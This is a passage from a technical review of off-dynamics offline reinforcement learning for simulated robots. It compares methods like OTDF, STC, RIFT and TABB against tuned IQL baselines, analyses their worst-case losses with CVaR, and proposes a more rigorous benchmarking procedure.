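Pooled baselines did surprisingly well. SAC trained on both domains without correction performed well under many kinds of shift. When the source data were offline, some pooled baselines beat H2O and the versions of PAR and VGDF that imitate recorded actions. One of these baselines, RLPD, combines ten value networks and beat the specialised methods on many tasks. When both datasets were offline, pooled IQL and a similar pooled learner beat DARA and BOSA on some tasks.

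Better data did not reliably help either. In a wider set of experiments with Ant and Walker2d, expert source data again often gave worse results than medium or medium-replay data. With five times the friction on Ant, the scores of pooled IQL and BOSA fell with expert data. Expert target data did not guarantee a good policy, and random target data usually led to a poor one.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a larger shift isn't always harder to handle. One example is the severely restricted Ant ankles mentioned earlier, and another is Walker2d with five times the gravity, where PAR with an imitation term did quite well. A policy's return in the source domain also didn't predict its return in the target domain. On Ant with half the friction, VGDF did well in the target domain and poorly in the source domain, while DARC did the reverse. An engineer therefore can't identify the dangerous settings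 from the size of the shift or the policy's performance in the simulator.

The benchmark's results appear as charts, so the exact size of its largest losses is not available. Lyu and colleagues also used one set of hyperparameters for each method on most tasks, which they say partly explains some poor scores. Some of the failures may therefore come from tuning.

### Gains and losses in 24 settings

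Losses can be calculated from a table in *RIFT* that covers gravity and morphology shifts for four robots, with three grades of source data and 5,000 medium-quality target transitions. The scores for every method except RIFT come from *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, which introduced STC. The differences below are each method's normalised score minus the pooled IQL score in the same setting.

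| Method | Average gain | Settings lost, of 24 | Worst loss | CVaR of the differences (worst six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSA | −5.3 | 18 | 50.7 | −20.4 |
| IGDF | −0.7 | 14 | 17.3 | −6.9 |
| DARA | −0.3 | 15 | 5.9 | −3.8 |
| SRPO | +0.2 | 11 | 6.7 | −5.1 |
| OTDF | +5.9 | 6 | 23.6 | −7.4 |
| STC | +15.3 | 3 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| RIFT | +26.7 | 0 | none | +6.2 |

OTDF, which filters source transitions using optimal transport, is the clearest example of a method with a good average but severe losses. Its average is 5.7 points higher than SRPO's, but its worst loss is more than three times as large. STC, which repairs the actions in source transitions, and RIFT, which generates new high-reward transitions, have the best averages and the least severe losses. The results in this table therefore show no general trade-off between a high average and avoiding severe losses.

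A CVaR of the scores themselves would have hidden OTDF's problem. OTDF's six lowest scores average 15.6 and pooled IQL's average 11.5, so OTDF would look safer. But those six scores come from a different set of settings for each method, as in the invented example at the start.

Some of these losses are no larger than chance would produce. Suppose two methods were equally good in every setting, and each had a standard deviation of 5 across seeds, which is typical of this table. The difference between their five-seed averages would have a standard deviation of 3.2. Over 24 settings, the worst apparent loss would average about 6 points, and the CVaR would be about −4. The tails of DARA and SRPO are close to these figures, so they are weak evidence of real harm. The worst losses of OTDF, IGDF and BOSA are far larger than these figures.

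These are OTDF's six losses, with standard deviations over five seeds:

| Setting | Pooled IQL | OTDF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, morphology, medium-replay source | 41.5 ± 3.0 | 17.9 ± 13.4 | −23.6 |
| Walker2d, gravity, medium-expert source | 39.9 ± 13.1 | 30.2 ± 9.8 | −9.7 |
| HalfCheetah, morphology, medium-replay source | 11.0 ± 1.2 | 6.5 ± 1.4 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah, morphology, medium source | 24.5 ± 2.4 | 21.1 ± 7.6 | −3.4 |
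| Ant, morphology, medium-replay source | 65.9 ± 5.5 | 63.1 ± 5.9 | −2.8 |
| HalfCheetah, morphology, medium-expert source | 21.1 ± 2.8 | 20.8 ± 2.5 | −0.3 |

Only the first and third differences exceed the sum of the two standard deviations. By the same test, STC has one clear loss, of 5.0 points on HalfCheetah with a morphology shift and medium source data. RIFT's smallest gain, 0.4 points on Walker2d with changed gravity and medium-expert source data, is well within seed variation and might be a small loss.

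The same papers include twelve further settings that pair medium source data with medium-expert or expert target data. OTDF lost to pooled IQL in five of them, by up to 11.0 points; STC lost in three, by up to 4.1 points; and RIFT lost in one, by 3.8 points. Under friction shifts, STC's worst loss was the 13.6 points on Ant reported earlier, and RIFT lost 2.6 points on Hopper with medium-expert target data. STC's maximum loss of 5.0 points and RIFT's lack of losses therefore hold only for the original 24 settings.

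*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* describes STC's shortfalls against the best competing method as marginal. But on Walker2d with changed gravity and medium-expert source data, STC scored 34.9, compared with 46.4 for SRPO.

Some standard deviations suggest that individual seeds may also fall far below the average. On Hopper with a morphology shift and expert target data, STC scored 53.2 ± 50.3. Two runs near 115 and three near 12 would produce almost exactly this result. Pooled IQL scored 15.5 there, so STC's average advantage of 37.7 points could come from two high-scoring runs, with the other three no better than pooled IQL. RIFT's score in that setting, 62.4 ± 40.9, could reflect a similar split. Confirming either split would require the individual scores.

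### Comparing methods with better-tuned baselines

Pooled IQL is an easy baseline to beat because its source weight is always one half. *RIFT* trains its IQL baseline with or without source data, whichever scores higher on the task. The results for this baseline cover the eight settings where both datasets were of medium quality. The first two IQL columns come from the STC experiments, and "retuned IQL" comes from those in *RIFT*.

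| Setting | Pooled IQL | Target-only IQL | Retuned IQL | OTDF | STC | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, gravity | 10.2 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 45.1 | 42.6 | 40.8 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 39.6 | 0.6 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Hopper, gravity | 11.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 43.4 | 60.4 |
| Walker2d, gravity | 28.1 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 36.6 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| Ant, morphology | 71.4 | 76.8 | 76.9 | 75.1 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
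| HalfCheetah, morphology | 24.5 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 57.9 |
| Hopper, morphology | 15.9 | 42.5 | 55.5 | 16.4 | 43.1 | 69.4 |
| Walker2d, morphology | 31.5 | 43.1 | 49.2 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| Total | 232.4 | 282.0 | 359.5 | 309.9 | 366.5 | 451.3 |

Retuned IQL beats OTDF by 49.6 points in total and nearly matches STC, although it doesn't correct for the dynamics shift. In five of the eight settings, the version without source data did better. Simple changes to the target data were also competitive. Repeating the highest-reward target transitions gave a total of 384.5, and adding points interpolated between target transitions gave 394.5, both with the same choice of source weight.

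In the *RIFT* experiments, IQL totalled 234.0 when it pooled source data at a weight of one half on every task, and 312.4 when it trained only on target data. Choosing the better option for each task added another 47.1 points, but that choice used target returns, which an offline user does not have. Either option could be much worse than the other on a single task. Pooling scored 38.6 points lower than target-only training on Hopper with changed gravity, but 39.4 points higher on HalfCheetah with changed gravity.

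RIFT benefited from the same selection. The averages given earlier for its two fixed choices correspond to totals of 280.5 with a source weight of one half and 392.3 with no recorded source transitions in policy training. The first is below OTDF's 309.9. Choosing between the two for each task raised the total to 451.3, which is 217.3 points above pooled IQL in the same experiments. Of that gain, 78.4 points came from leaving the source data out of IQL, 79.9 from adding RIFT's generated transitions, and 59.0 from the choice for each task. The paper reports only totals for the fixed weights, so it is unclear whether RIFT would still avoid losses if the weight were fixed.

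STC also had a tuning advantage. Its published scores use the best of four configurations for each environment, while pooled IQL had only one. If four configurations were equally good and each had a standard deviation of 10 across seeds, the best of the four five-seed averages would still exceed their common true average by about 4.6 points, nearly as much as STC's worst loss in the 24 settings.

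The target-only column also allows a test for negative transfer, which a comparison with pooled IQL does not. OTDF lost to pooled IQL in one of these eight settings, by 3.4 points. It lost to target-only IQL in four, with a CVaR of −20.0 over the worst two. The worst loss was on Hopper with a morphology shift, where OTDF scored 16.4 and target-only training scored 42.5. Pooled IQL scored 15.9 there, so OTDF appeared to make a small gain over it.

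STC lost to the same target-only scores in one setting, by 2.8 points, but this result depends on who trained the baseline. Target-only IQL totalled 282.0 in the STC experiments and 312.4 in the *RIFT* experiments. Against the higher scores, STC lost in both Hopper settings, by 9.3 and 12.4 points. RIFT's only loss against either set of scores was 0.7 points or less, well within seed variation.

### When better target data make the scores collapse

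*Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports results for TABB, which weights source transitions by their Bellman targets. The results cover 18 combinations of source and target data quality, nine using HalfCheetah with a morphology shift and nine using Ant with restricted joints. The table shows normalised scores averaged over three grades of source data.

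| Robot and target data | Pooled IQL | DROCO | MOBODY | TABB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 34.1 | 34.2 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 23.5 | 23.9 | 27.0 | 42.9 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 53.2 |
| Ant, medium | 47.7 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Ant, medium-expert | 43.8 | 36.6 | 49.0 | 65.7 |
| Ant, expert | 34.2 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 87.0 |

TABB had the highest score in all 18 combinations. With expert target data on HalfCheetah, the five baselines (the three shown plus DARA and BOSA) scored between 2.4 and 9.3 across every grade of source data. With medium target data, they scored between 19.3 and 42.2.

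Loss rates can miss a collapse that a method shares with its reference. Over the 18 combinations, MOBODY scored 4.5 points higher than pooled IQL on average and never more than 1.9 points lower. In three of those combinations, however, MOBODY scored below 9, so its policy was nearly useless. The comparison shows almost no loss there because pooled IQL had collapsed too.

In the paper's main locomotion results, all eight methods, including TABB, also failed on Hopper with changed friction, scoring between 7.8 and 8.2 with standard deviations of at most 0.3. TABB tied for the best score in this setting despite failing, and that score was far below its average of 48.7 over all 12 locomotion settings.

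Across the same 12 settings, SRPO averaged only 0.5 points less than pooled IQL, but this small gap hides large losses in some settings. On HalfCheetah with changed friction, SRPO scored 5.1 and pooled IQL scored 45.0. On the four door-opening tasks, SRPO never scored above 1.4, while pooled IQL scored between 37.4 and 68.6.

The size of the tail can also depend on who runs the experiment and how much target data they use. DROCO lost to pooled IQL in three of the 32 settings in its own paper, which used a tenth of the usual target data. In the 18 combinations here, with 5,000 target transitions, it lost in 13, by up to 12.7 points. The dynamics shifts also differ, so these comparisons do not show which difference mattered.

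Better source data sometimes made the failures worse. On Ant with expert target data, pooled IQL scored 59.6 with medium source data and 18.7 with medium-expert source data. This 40.9-point difference is more than twice the first score's standard deviation of 18.5. TABB scored 83.7 and 90.3 in the same two settings.

### Does greater reliance on source data explain the losses?

Heavy reliance on source data explains some of the large losses, but several others have a different or uncertain cause. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the source weight but not the learner. In the STC experiments, removing the source data from IQL raised its score in six of the eight medium-quality settings, including by 35.0 points on Hopper with changed gravity. In TABB's ablation, described earlier, training the policy on source actions as well as target actions caused large drops on HalfCheetah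 and Hopper. The online experiments by Hemo and colleagues also fit this explanation, since plain mixing deteriorated on Walker2d when the dynamics gap was large.

Similar experiments also contain counterexamples. Removing source data lowered IQL's score from 39.6 to 0.6 on HalfCheetah with changed gravity. Training TABB's policy on source actions made almost no difference on Ant, where it scored 41.7 with them and 40.9 without. Source data therefore do the most harm when the target data alone could have produced a reasonable policy, and can be indispensable otherwise.

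Adding target data while keeping the source weight fixed helps to separate these causes. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* includes results for 5,000 and 100,000 target transitions. These are the scores of IQL in three of the settings:

| Setting, medium source and target data | Pooled, 5,000 target transitions | Target-only, 5,000 | Pooled, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
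| Hopper, gravity | 11.2 | 46.2 | 18.0 |
| Hopper, morphology | 15.9 | 42.5 | 21.5 |
| Walker2d, morphology | 31.5 | 43.1 | 75.6 |

On Hopper, pooled training with 100,000 target transitions still did much worse than training on 5,000 target transitions alone, so the source data are the most plausible cause of that failure. On Walker2d, the same increase in target data improved pooled IQL by 44.1 points, although half of every batch still came from the source. Most of its earlier shortfall therefore came from having too little target data. With 100,000 target transitions, pooled IQL also outscored OTDF (64.2) and STC (67.4) on Walker2d, although both had beaten it with 5,000.

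In this comparison, methods that use more source data do not consistently have worse tails. STC keeps every source transition, repaired or not, and has a much milder tail than OTDF, which rejects a fifth of them. BOSA excludes transitions that look implausible in the target domain when it learns values, yet it has the worst tail of all.

The opposite happened in the setting with OTDF's worst loss, Walker2d with a morphology shift and medium-replay source data. The three methods that exclude source transitions from value learning scored lowest (BOSA 15.3, OTDF 17.9 and IGDF 24.2), while methods that kept all the source data scored between 36.0 (SRPO) and 63.1 (STC). Excluding transitions may have removed useful source data. Another possible explanation is the flaw described earlier in some filters, whose policies still learn from rejected transitions using values that were never fitted. A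 third is OTDF's constraint, which keeps its policy close to the medium-quality target behaviour.

BOSA's results also varied with the kind of source data. It scored below pooled IQL in all eight settings with medium-replay source data, by 14.6 points on average. With medium and medium-expert data, it averaged only 1.2 and 0.2 points lower. Medium-replay data come from many stages of a policy's training, so they mix good behaviour with bad. The results do not show whether this mixture or BOSA's dynamics estimates caused its lower scores.

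Such collapses also occur without a dynamics shift. *FaST* (2026) studies offline learning with synthetic transitions and tests two ways of favouring actions with a high estimated advantage. One discards low-advantage transitions, and the other keeps the states but chooses new actions. All the collapses in the study occurred on medium-expert data, which combine recordings from two policies. On HalfCheetah, both methods scored more than 20 points lower than training on the real data. Because the methods differ but fell to the same level, *FaST* attributes the failure to the advantage estimate they share. It suggests that a value function fitted to both policies can rank the weaker policy's actions higher in states that both visit.

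On Hopper, the same two versions collapsed with IQL but not with a different learner. IQL, which most of these methods build on, may therefore cause some of the severe failures in off-dynamics results. Pooling medium source data with expert target data also mixes two policies, so the same mechanism could contribute to the collapses on HalfCheetah.

Reliance on source data probably doesn't fully explain those collapses. In a similar setting in *RIFT*, with a HalfCheetah morphology shift, medium source data and expert target data, all eight methods scored between 7.4 and 12.3. RIFT scored 12.3 even though its experimenters could leave recorded source transitions out of policy training. TABB's success in its version of this setting may come as much from its learned representations or value estimates as from its target-only policy training. TABB's published tests don't separate these causes.

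Finally, whether a method gains or loses can depend on which target transitions the learner receives. *RIFT* retrained the whole method on four random subsets of 4,000 transitions from each target dataset. On Walker2d with changed gravity, RIFT beat retuned IQL by 15.9 points with all 5,000 transitions but lost by an average of 10.4 points with the subsets. Much of this reversal came from retuned IQL, whose score rose from 30.6 to 47.8 even though it had less data. On Walker2d with a morphology shift, RIFT went from a gain of 3.6 points to a loss of 7.8. The source domain and the dynamics shift stayed the same in each comparison.

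## What should a robustness assessment measure?

An assessment designed to find rare, severe failures would report losses directly, so that readers would not have to infer them from tables of means. It would also avoid relying on summary statistics that exclude these failures by design.

### Comparing summary statistics

Suppose two methods each train with five seeds in four settings, which gives 20 normalised scores per method. These invented scores run from lowest to highest:

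- **Method A:** 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58, 59, 60, 60, 60, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66, 67, 68
- **Method B:** 3, 5, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75, 76, 77, 78

B usually scores about 10 points more than A, but two of its runs collapsed.

| Summary | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60.0 | 63.4 | B |
| Median | 60.0 | 69.5 | B |
| Interquartile mean | 60.0 | 69.1 | B |
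| Share of runs above 65 | 15% | 70% | B |
| Share of runs above 50 | 100% | 90% | A |
| Worst score | 52 | 3 | A |
| CVaR, worst quarter of runs | 54.0 | 39.4 | A |
| CVaR, worst tenth of runs | 52.5 | 4.0 | A |

The *interquartile mean* (IQM) discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. For B, it discards the five lowest scores (3, 5, 62, 63 and 64), so the two collapsed runs don't affect it. If those two runs had scored 60 and 61 instead, B's mean would rise from 63.4 to 69.1, but its IQM would not change. If all five seeds of one setting collapsed to a score of 4, the mean would fall to about 55, but the IQM would still be 69.1.

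Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM because a few exceptional scores can dominate a mean, and a median stays the same even if nearly half the tasks score zero. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that the median was still very uncertain with 50 runs, whereas the IQM was much more precise. The IQM is therefore a good measure of typical performance. For the tails, they recommend a *performance profile*, a curve that shows the share of runs scoring above each threshold. The rows for 50 and 65 give two points on each method's curve. B's curve is higher at 65 and lower at 50, so neither method is better at every threshold.

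B can also do better than A on two of their other measures. One is the probability that a randomly chosen run of B beats one of A. It is 84%, because it ignores the size of each win or loss. The other is the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall below a desired score. If the desired score is 100, the gap is 40.0 for A and 36.6 for B, but if it is 50, the gap is 0 for A and 4.6 for B. An engineer who needs every robot to reach 50 should therefore set the desired score to 50.

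Tanaka and Mahmood propose measuring the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the task's score range. On a scale from 0 to 100, this is about 14% for A and 72% for B. If only one of B's 20 runs had collapsed, B's figure would be about 19%. They chose these percentiles so that a single extreme run could not distort the measure, but in a set of 20 runs, that extreme run may be the failure an engineer is looking for.

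A small spread can mean that every run failed. Tanaka and Mahmood compared four algorithms on 48 tasks but left 27 of the tasks out of their main measure of spread, because on each of those at least one algorithm scored poorly even in its 95th-percentile run. Methods can also rank differently on spread than on typical performance. Chan and colleagues found that the algorithms with the best medians were not always the most reliable, both in continuous control and on 60 Atari games. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* reports CVaR alongside interquartile ranges because those ranges exclude the tails.

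### An assessment procedure

The following procedure covers the three places where a failure tail can occur:

1. Before seeing any target returns, fix the list of settings, the tuning budget and the rule for ending training.
2. Train the new method, a target-only reference and a pooled reference with the same learner and the same tuning budget.
3. Give all three the same target datasets and test them from the same starting states. Subtract each reference's score from the method's score in every setting.
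4. For each reference, report the average difference, the loss rate, the worst loss and the CVaR of the differences across settings.
5. Within each setting, report the CVaR across training seeds and the share of seeds below a stated failure threshold.
6. Test each final policy for enough episodes to estimate the CVaR across episodes.
7. Repeat the comparison for different shift sizes, grades of source data and amounts of target data.
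8. Publish the score of every run.

Both references are necessary, and both need tuning, as the results for OTDF and retuned IQL showed. The same issue arises in robust reinforcement learning. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared three offline generative-model methods against two kinds of reference. The methods scored 9.8 points above the average of six standard algorithms, but only 2.5 points above IQL, the algorithm on which all three were built (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Much of the 9.8-point gain therefore reflects the strength of IQL.

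Testing every method under the same conditions also makes the differences between their scores less noisy. If two methods' scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10, their difference has a standard deviation of 14.1. If shared conditions give the scores a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 6.3. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests every policy on the same prepared schedule of starting states and random disturbances.

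Steps 4 and 5 separate seeds from settings because the same scores can result from two different problems. Suppose a method has 25 runs, five seeds in each of five settings. Twenty runs score 70 and five score 5. The failures may all be in one setting, or each setting may have one failed seed.

| Pattern of failures | Mean | CVaR of all runs | CVaR across settings | CVaR across seeds, averaged over settings |
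|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting always fails | 57 | 5 | 5 | 57 |
| One seed in five fails in every setting | 57 | 5 | 57 | 5 |

Each CVaR here is the average of the worst fifth of results. The mean, the performance profile and the CVaR over all runs are the same in both cases. However, an engineer who can test policies before use could fix the second problem, but not the first, by training again with a new seed.

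Step 7 can require many training runs. Three shift sizes, three grades of source data and three amounts of target data make 27 combinations. For four robots and four kinds of shift, that is 432 settings, or 6,480 runs with five seeds and three methods. Changing one factor at a time from a central combination requires only seven combinations, or 1,680 runs. But this would miss interactions between factors, which may matter because source data did the most harm in the published results when the target data alone could produce a reasonable policy. Adding the eight combinations of extreme values covers many of these interactions and brings the total to 3,600 runs.

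### Source data built to mislead

Ordinary benchmark shifts may never produce the kind of source data that misleads a learner most. An experimenter can build such data deliberately, using a task that the robot can complete in two ways:

1. Choose a maze with a short passage and a longer detour. Leave the passage open in the source domain and block it in the target domain. Keep everything else the same, so that the average difference in dynamics is small.
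2. Record expert source trajectories through the passage. Replace 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the ordinary source data with them.
3. Record two target datasets, one with a few failed attempts to use the passage and one without any.
4. Check that the passage really fails in the target domain and that target-only training learns the detour. Otherwise the source data have little performance to destroy.
5. As a control, replace the misleading trajectories with the same number of source trajectories along the detour.

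The comparison in step 5 separates the effect of the misleading route from the effect of having more expert data. The different shares in step 2 show where a method fails, and they should be closely spaced around any sudden drop like the one in the earlier shortcut example.

The target dataset with failed attempts tests whether a method can learn from them to rely less on the source recordings. The dataset without them gives the learner no evidence that the passage is blocked. In that case, the experimenter can create a second target domain in which the passage is open. The source data and recorded target data are identical for both domains, so the learner must produce the same policy, apart from random variation between seeds.

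No learner can get both cases right from identical data, so this test measures how cautious a method is. The experimenter should report both results, because a method that ignored all source data would appear perfect if only the blocked passage were tested.

A running robot has no passage to block, but an experimenter can search for a shift with a similar effect. The experimenter trains a policy in the source domain, then tests it under many target shifts that change the next states by about the same amount on average. The shifts that reduce the policy's return most are good candidates. The final comparison should use new seeds, because some candidates will have looked harmful by chance.

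### What five seeds can show

If 10% of training runs fail, the probability that none of five independent runs fails is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance that five seeds all succeed | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

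Five successes in five runs are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 45%. With no failures in 20 runs the limit is 14%, and with none in 100 it is 3%. One failure in five runs gives a hardly more precise estimate, since it is compatible with any failure rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

Five seeds can reveal a setting in which a method nearly always fails, or a large difference in average scores. They are too few to estimate CVaR for the worst tenth of seeds, because a tenth of five seeds is only half a run. An engineer also cannot infer rare failures from the mean and standard deviation by assuming a normal distribution. When Tanaka and Mahmood tested the distributions from their 100-run experiments, only about 32% were consistent with a normal distribution.

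A whole benchmark provides more information about failures than any one setting. If 10% of runs failed in each of 24 settings, the chance of seeing no failure in 120 runs would be about three in a million. But means and standard deviations can leave failures ambiguous, as with STC on Hopper, so tables should also report the number of failed runs. Pooling the settings also cannot establish the failure rate in a particular setting, which an engineer with one robot needs to know.

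An assessment should collect several target datasets and compare all methods on each one, because runs with different seeds on the same target dataset all share its gaps in coverage.

### Choosing a policy without target returns

An offline user has to choose hyperparameters and a stopping point before the robot acts in the target domain. An experimenter with a target simulator can test every candidate and report the best, but that result tends to overstate the performance an offline user would get, as with STC's four configurations.

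Agarwal and colleagues found large effects of this kind on the Atari benchmark. Some researchers had reported each run's highest score during training, while others had reported its final score. Under these different rules, the algorithm CURL appeared better than an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published results.

Selecting the best seed hides failures more completely. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. Its learning curves show six seeds, but its transfer results use only the best training run. If 30% of runs failed, all six would fail only 0.07% of the time, so the selected run would almost always be a success. The transfer results therefore show how a good policy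 performs in different environments, but not how often training produces one.

There are several ways to make the choice fairly:

- **Fix the rule in advance.** Chen and colleagues use the final policy for nearly every algorithm in RobustRLlib. The exception is RFQI, which keeps its original rule of selecting the best checkpoint.
- **Tune on other settings.** An experimenter can choose hyperparameters on three robots and report results on the fourth, then repeat this for each robot. The same approach works for kinds of shift.
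- **Use held-back target data.** This avoids new trials, but holding back one of only five episodes leaves the learner with 20% less data and gives a very uncertain estimate.
- **Count target tests as target data.** Testing ten policies for five episodes of 1,000 steps takes 50,000 target steps, ten times the usual ODRL dataset. The target-only reference should have the same number of additional steps.

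The assessment can also report the result of the best choice in hindsight next to the result of the fair rule. The difference is how much being able to test in the target domain would improve the result. Chan and colleagues' *drawdown*, the fall from the highest score reached so far, similarly measures the loss from a poor choice of stopping point. If a policy's score reaches 70 and later falls to 45, its drawdown is 25 points. A method with a small drawdown is easier to use because stopping at the wrong time lowers the score less.

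Source returns are not a safe substitute for target tests, as DARC's drop on Walker2d showed.

### Changes after training

After the target data are recorded, the target robot wears out, carries different loads and may respond more slowly. DROCO's tests of such changes did not include a policy trained only on target data. A better test would freeze the source-trained and target-only policies, then evaluate both under the same changes.

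RobustRLlib, published in October 2026, provides a broad set of such changes. Chen and colleagues tested policies under 273 perturbation configurations: 220 in the main comparison, 44 that isolate sources of disturbance, and nine in a study of combined disturbances. The standard tests, which used five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition, covered changes in dynamics, sensor readings, motor commands and response times. Reward errors required a separate test because they can affect a policy only while it is learning.

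The main comparison included 14 robust algorithms and six standard ones. For the MuJoCo robots, the smallest changes multiplied gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the largest multiplied them by 0.6 or 1.4. Averaged across all tasks, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the smallest changes and 5.1 points higher under the largest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew, but the robust algorithms lost about 5 points more. Because these figures are averages, the robust algorithms may still have scored lower than the standard ones in individual configurations.

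The kind of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do best. DR-SAC, which trains with randomised physical parameters, led under changed dynamics, as expected, but also under delayed actions. Chen and colleagues then combined several disturbances on Hopper and a pushing arm. The combination did more damage than any single disturbance, and the strongest online and offline algorithms both fell below half their undisturbed scores. Good results on ODRL's single shifts therefore do not show that a policy can handle several changes at once.

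An assessment should also count safety violations separately wherever a task has safety limits, because return and average success can hide them. In one experiment, two algorithms trained a robot arm to open a drawer, and both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes under changed conditions. However, one stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

Hamed and colleagues tested whether more varied training prepares a policy for later changes. They trained each algorithm without domain randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges of mass, friction, damping, motor strength and limb length. They tested the selected policies in 15 fixed environments close to normal conditions and 15 further away, with ten episodes in each. Wider randomisation did not reliably improve transfer, even when the training range included the test conditions. On a task of spinning an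 object with a finger, training on the narrowest range worked well in the more distant environments, even though they lay outside that range. The width of the training range is therefore not enough to predict how a policy will perform under later changes, so an engineer has to test it under those changes.

### Comparing policies with the best possible one

A fixed failure threshold detects collapses that a method shares with its reference. However, setting the threshold requires a standard of good performance, and the best return an expert policy reached may be far from the true optimum.

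Ouerdane and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing the task backwards. They choose the lowest possible total cost from each state and then derive dynamics for which it is correct. The simplest case has a single number s as its state and a cost of s² + a² per step, where a is the action. The next state is fs + ga. The method can make 2s² the lowest possible total cost in two domains with different dynamics:

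| | f | g | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain | 1.22 | 1 | −0.82s |
| Target domain | 0.87 | 0.5 | −0.58s |

If the source domain's best policy is used unchanged in the target domain, its total cost is about 2.11s², which is 5% above the minimum. Comparing learned policies with each other could not provide this percentage. The two domains have the same costs and optimal values, so only the dynamics can explain the loss. Ouerdane and colleagues do not test off-dynamics methods, but their construction could supply source and target domains for such a test.

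One study compared five standard algorithms on simulated arms and vehicles. On the arms with random starting states, TD3 came closest to the optimum and DDPG had a severe negative tail. With a fixed starting state, PPO came closest, while SAC and TD3 had bad failures. On vehicles with delayed controls, over 700 steps, PPO stayed near the optimum, while the other four algorithms had wide distributions with severe negative tails. The mean scores alone did not show these tails.

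They also describe an experiment that used 160 generated control problems to compare two versions of PPO that differed only in the optimiser used to update the network's weights. Each version trained on 80 problems. The variance of the cost relative to the optimum was 2.59 times as large with one optimiser as with the other. A seemingly minor choice such as the optimiser can thus change the tail, so methods being compared should use the same one.

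### Objections to measuring tails

The worst loss and the average both depend on which settings are included, but the worst loss also tends to grow as settings are added. If two methods are equally good and chance differences between them have a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst apparent loss averages about 4 points over eight settings, 6 over 24 and 7 over 80. Worst losses over different numbers of settings are therefore not comparable. Adding settings does not in itself worsen the loss rate or CVaR, apart from small-sample effects.

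An engineer can make the list less arbitrary by basing it on measurements. In one RobustRLlib experiment, Chen and colleagues used logs from a real robot to find its typical action delay (83 milliseconds) and command noise. They then tested milder and more severe values. For an off-dynamics method, an engineer might measure the range of floor friction at a site or the wear on a joint after a year of use.

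Tail estimates are also noisy. Training the reference twice with different seeds and comparing the two results shows how large a worst-case loss chance alone can produce. The worst settings can also be run again with new seeds. Rerunning the worst six of 24 settings with 20 seeds each takes 120 runs per method, the same as the original experiment with five seeds per setting. A loss caused by chance should mostly disappear in the new runs.

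Bootstrap intervals are computed by resampling the observed runs many times. Agarwal and colleagues found that they worked well for the median and IQM with ten runs per task but were too narrow with three. They can be misleading about rare failures when the sample is small, because resampling five successful runs never produces a failed one. In that case, the calculation that allowed a failure rate of up to 45% is more informative.

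The strongest objection is that averages are the right measure when failures are minor and reversible. If a sorting robot occasionally drops a soft parcel and someone picks it up, the operator should care about total output. In the first example, B's mean is 3.4 points higher than A's, but 10% of B's runs collapse. B is still the better choice unless each collapse does further harm equivalent to more than 34 points, for example by damaging equipment.

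The answer also depends on whether policies can be tested before use. If the engineer can detect and discard B's failed runs, the remaining policies average 70, compared with 60 for A, but this takes about 11% more training. It works only for failures that vary between seeds and that testing can detect safely.
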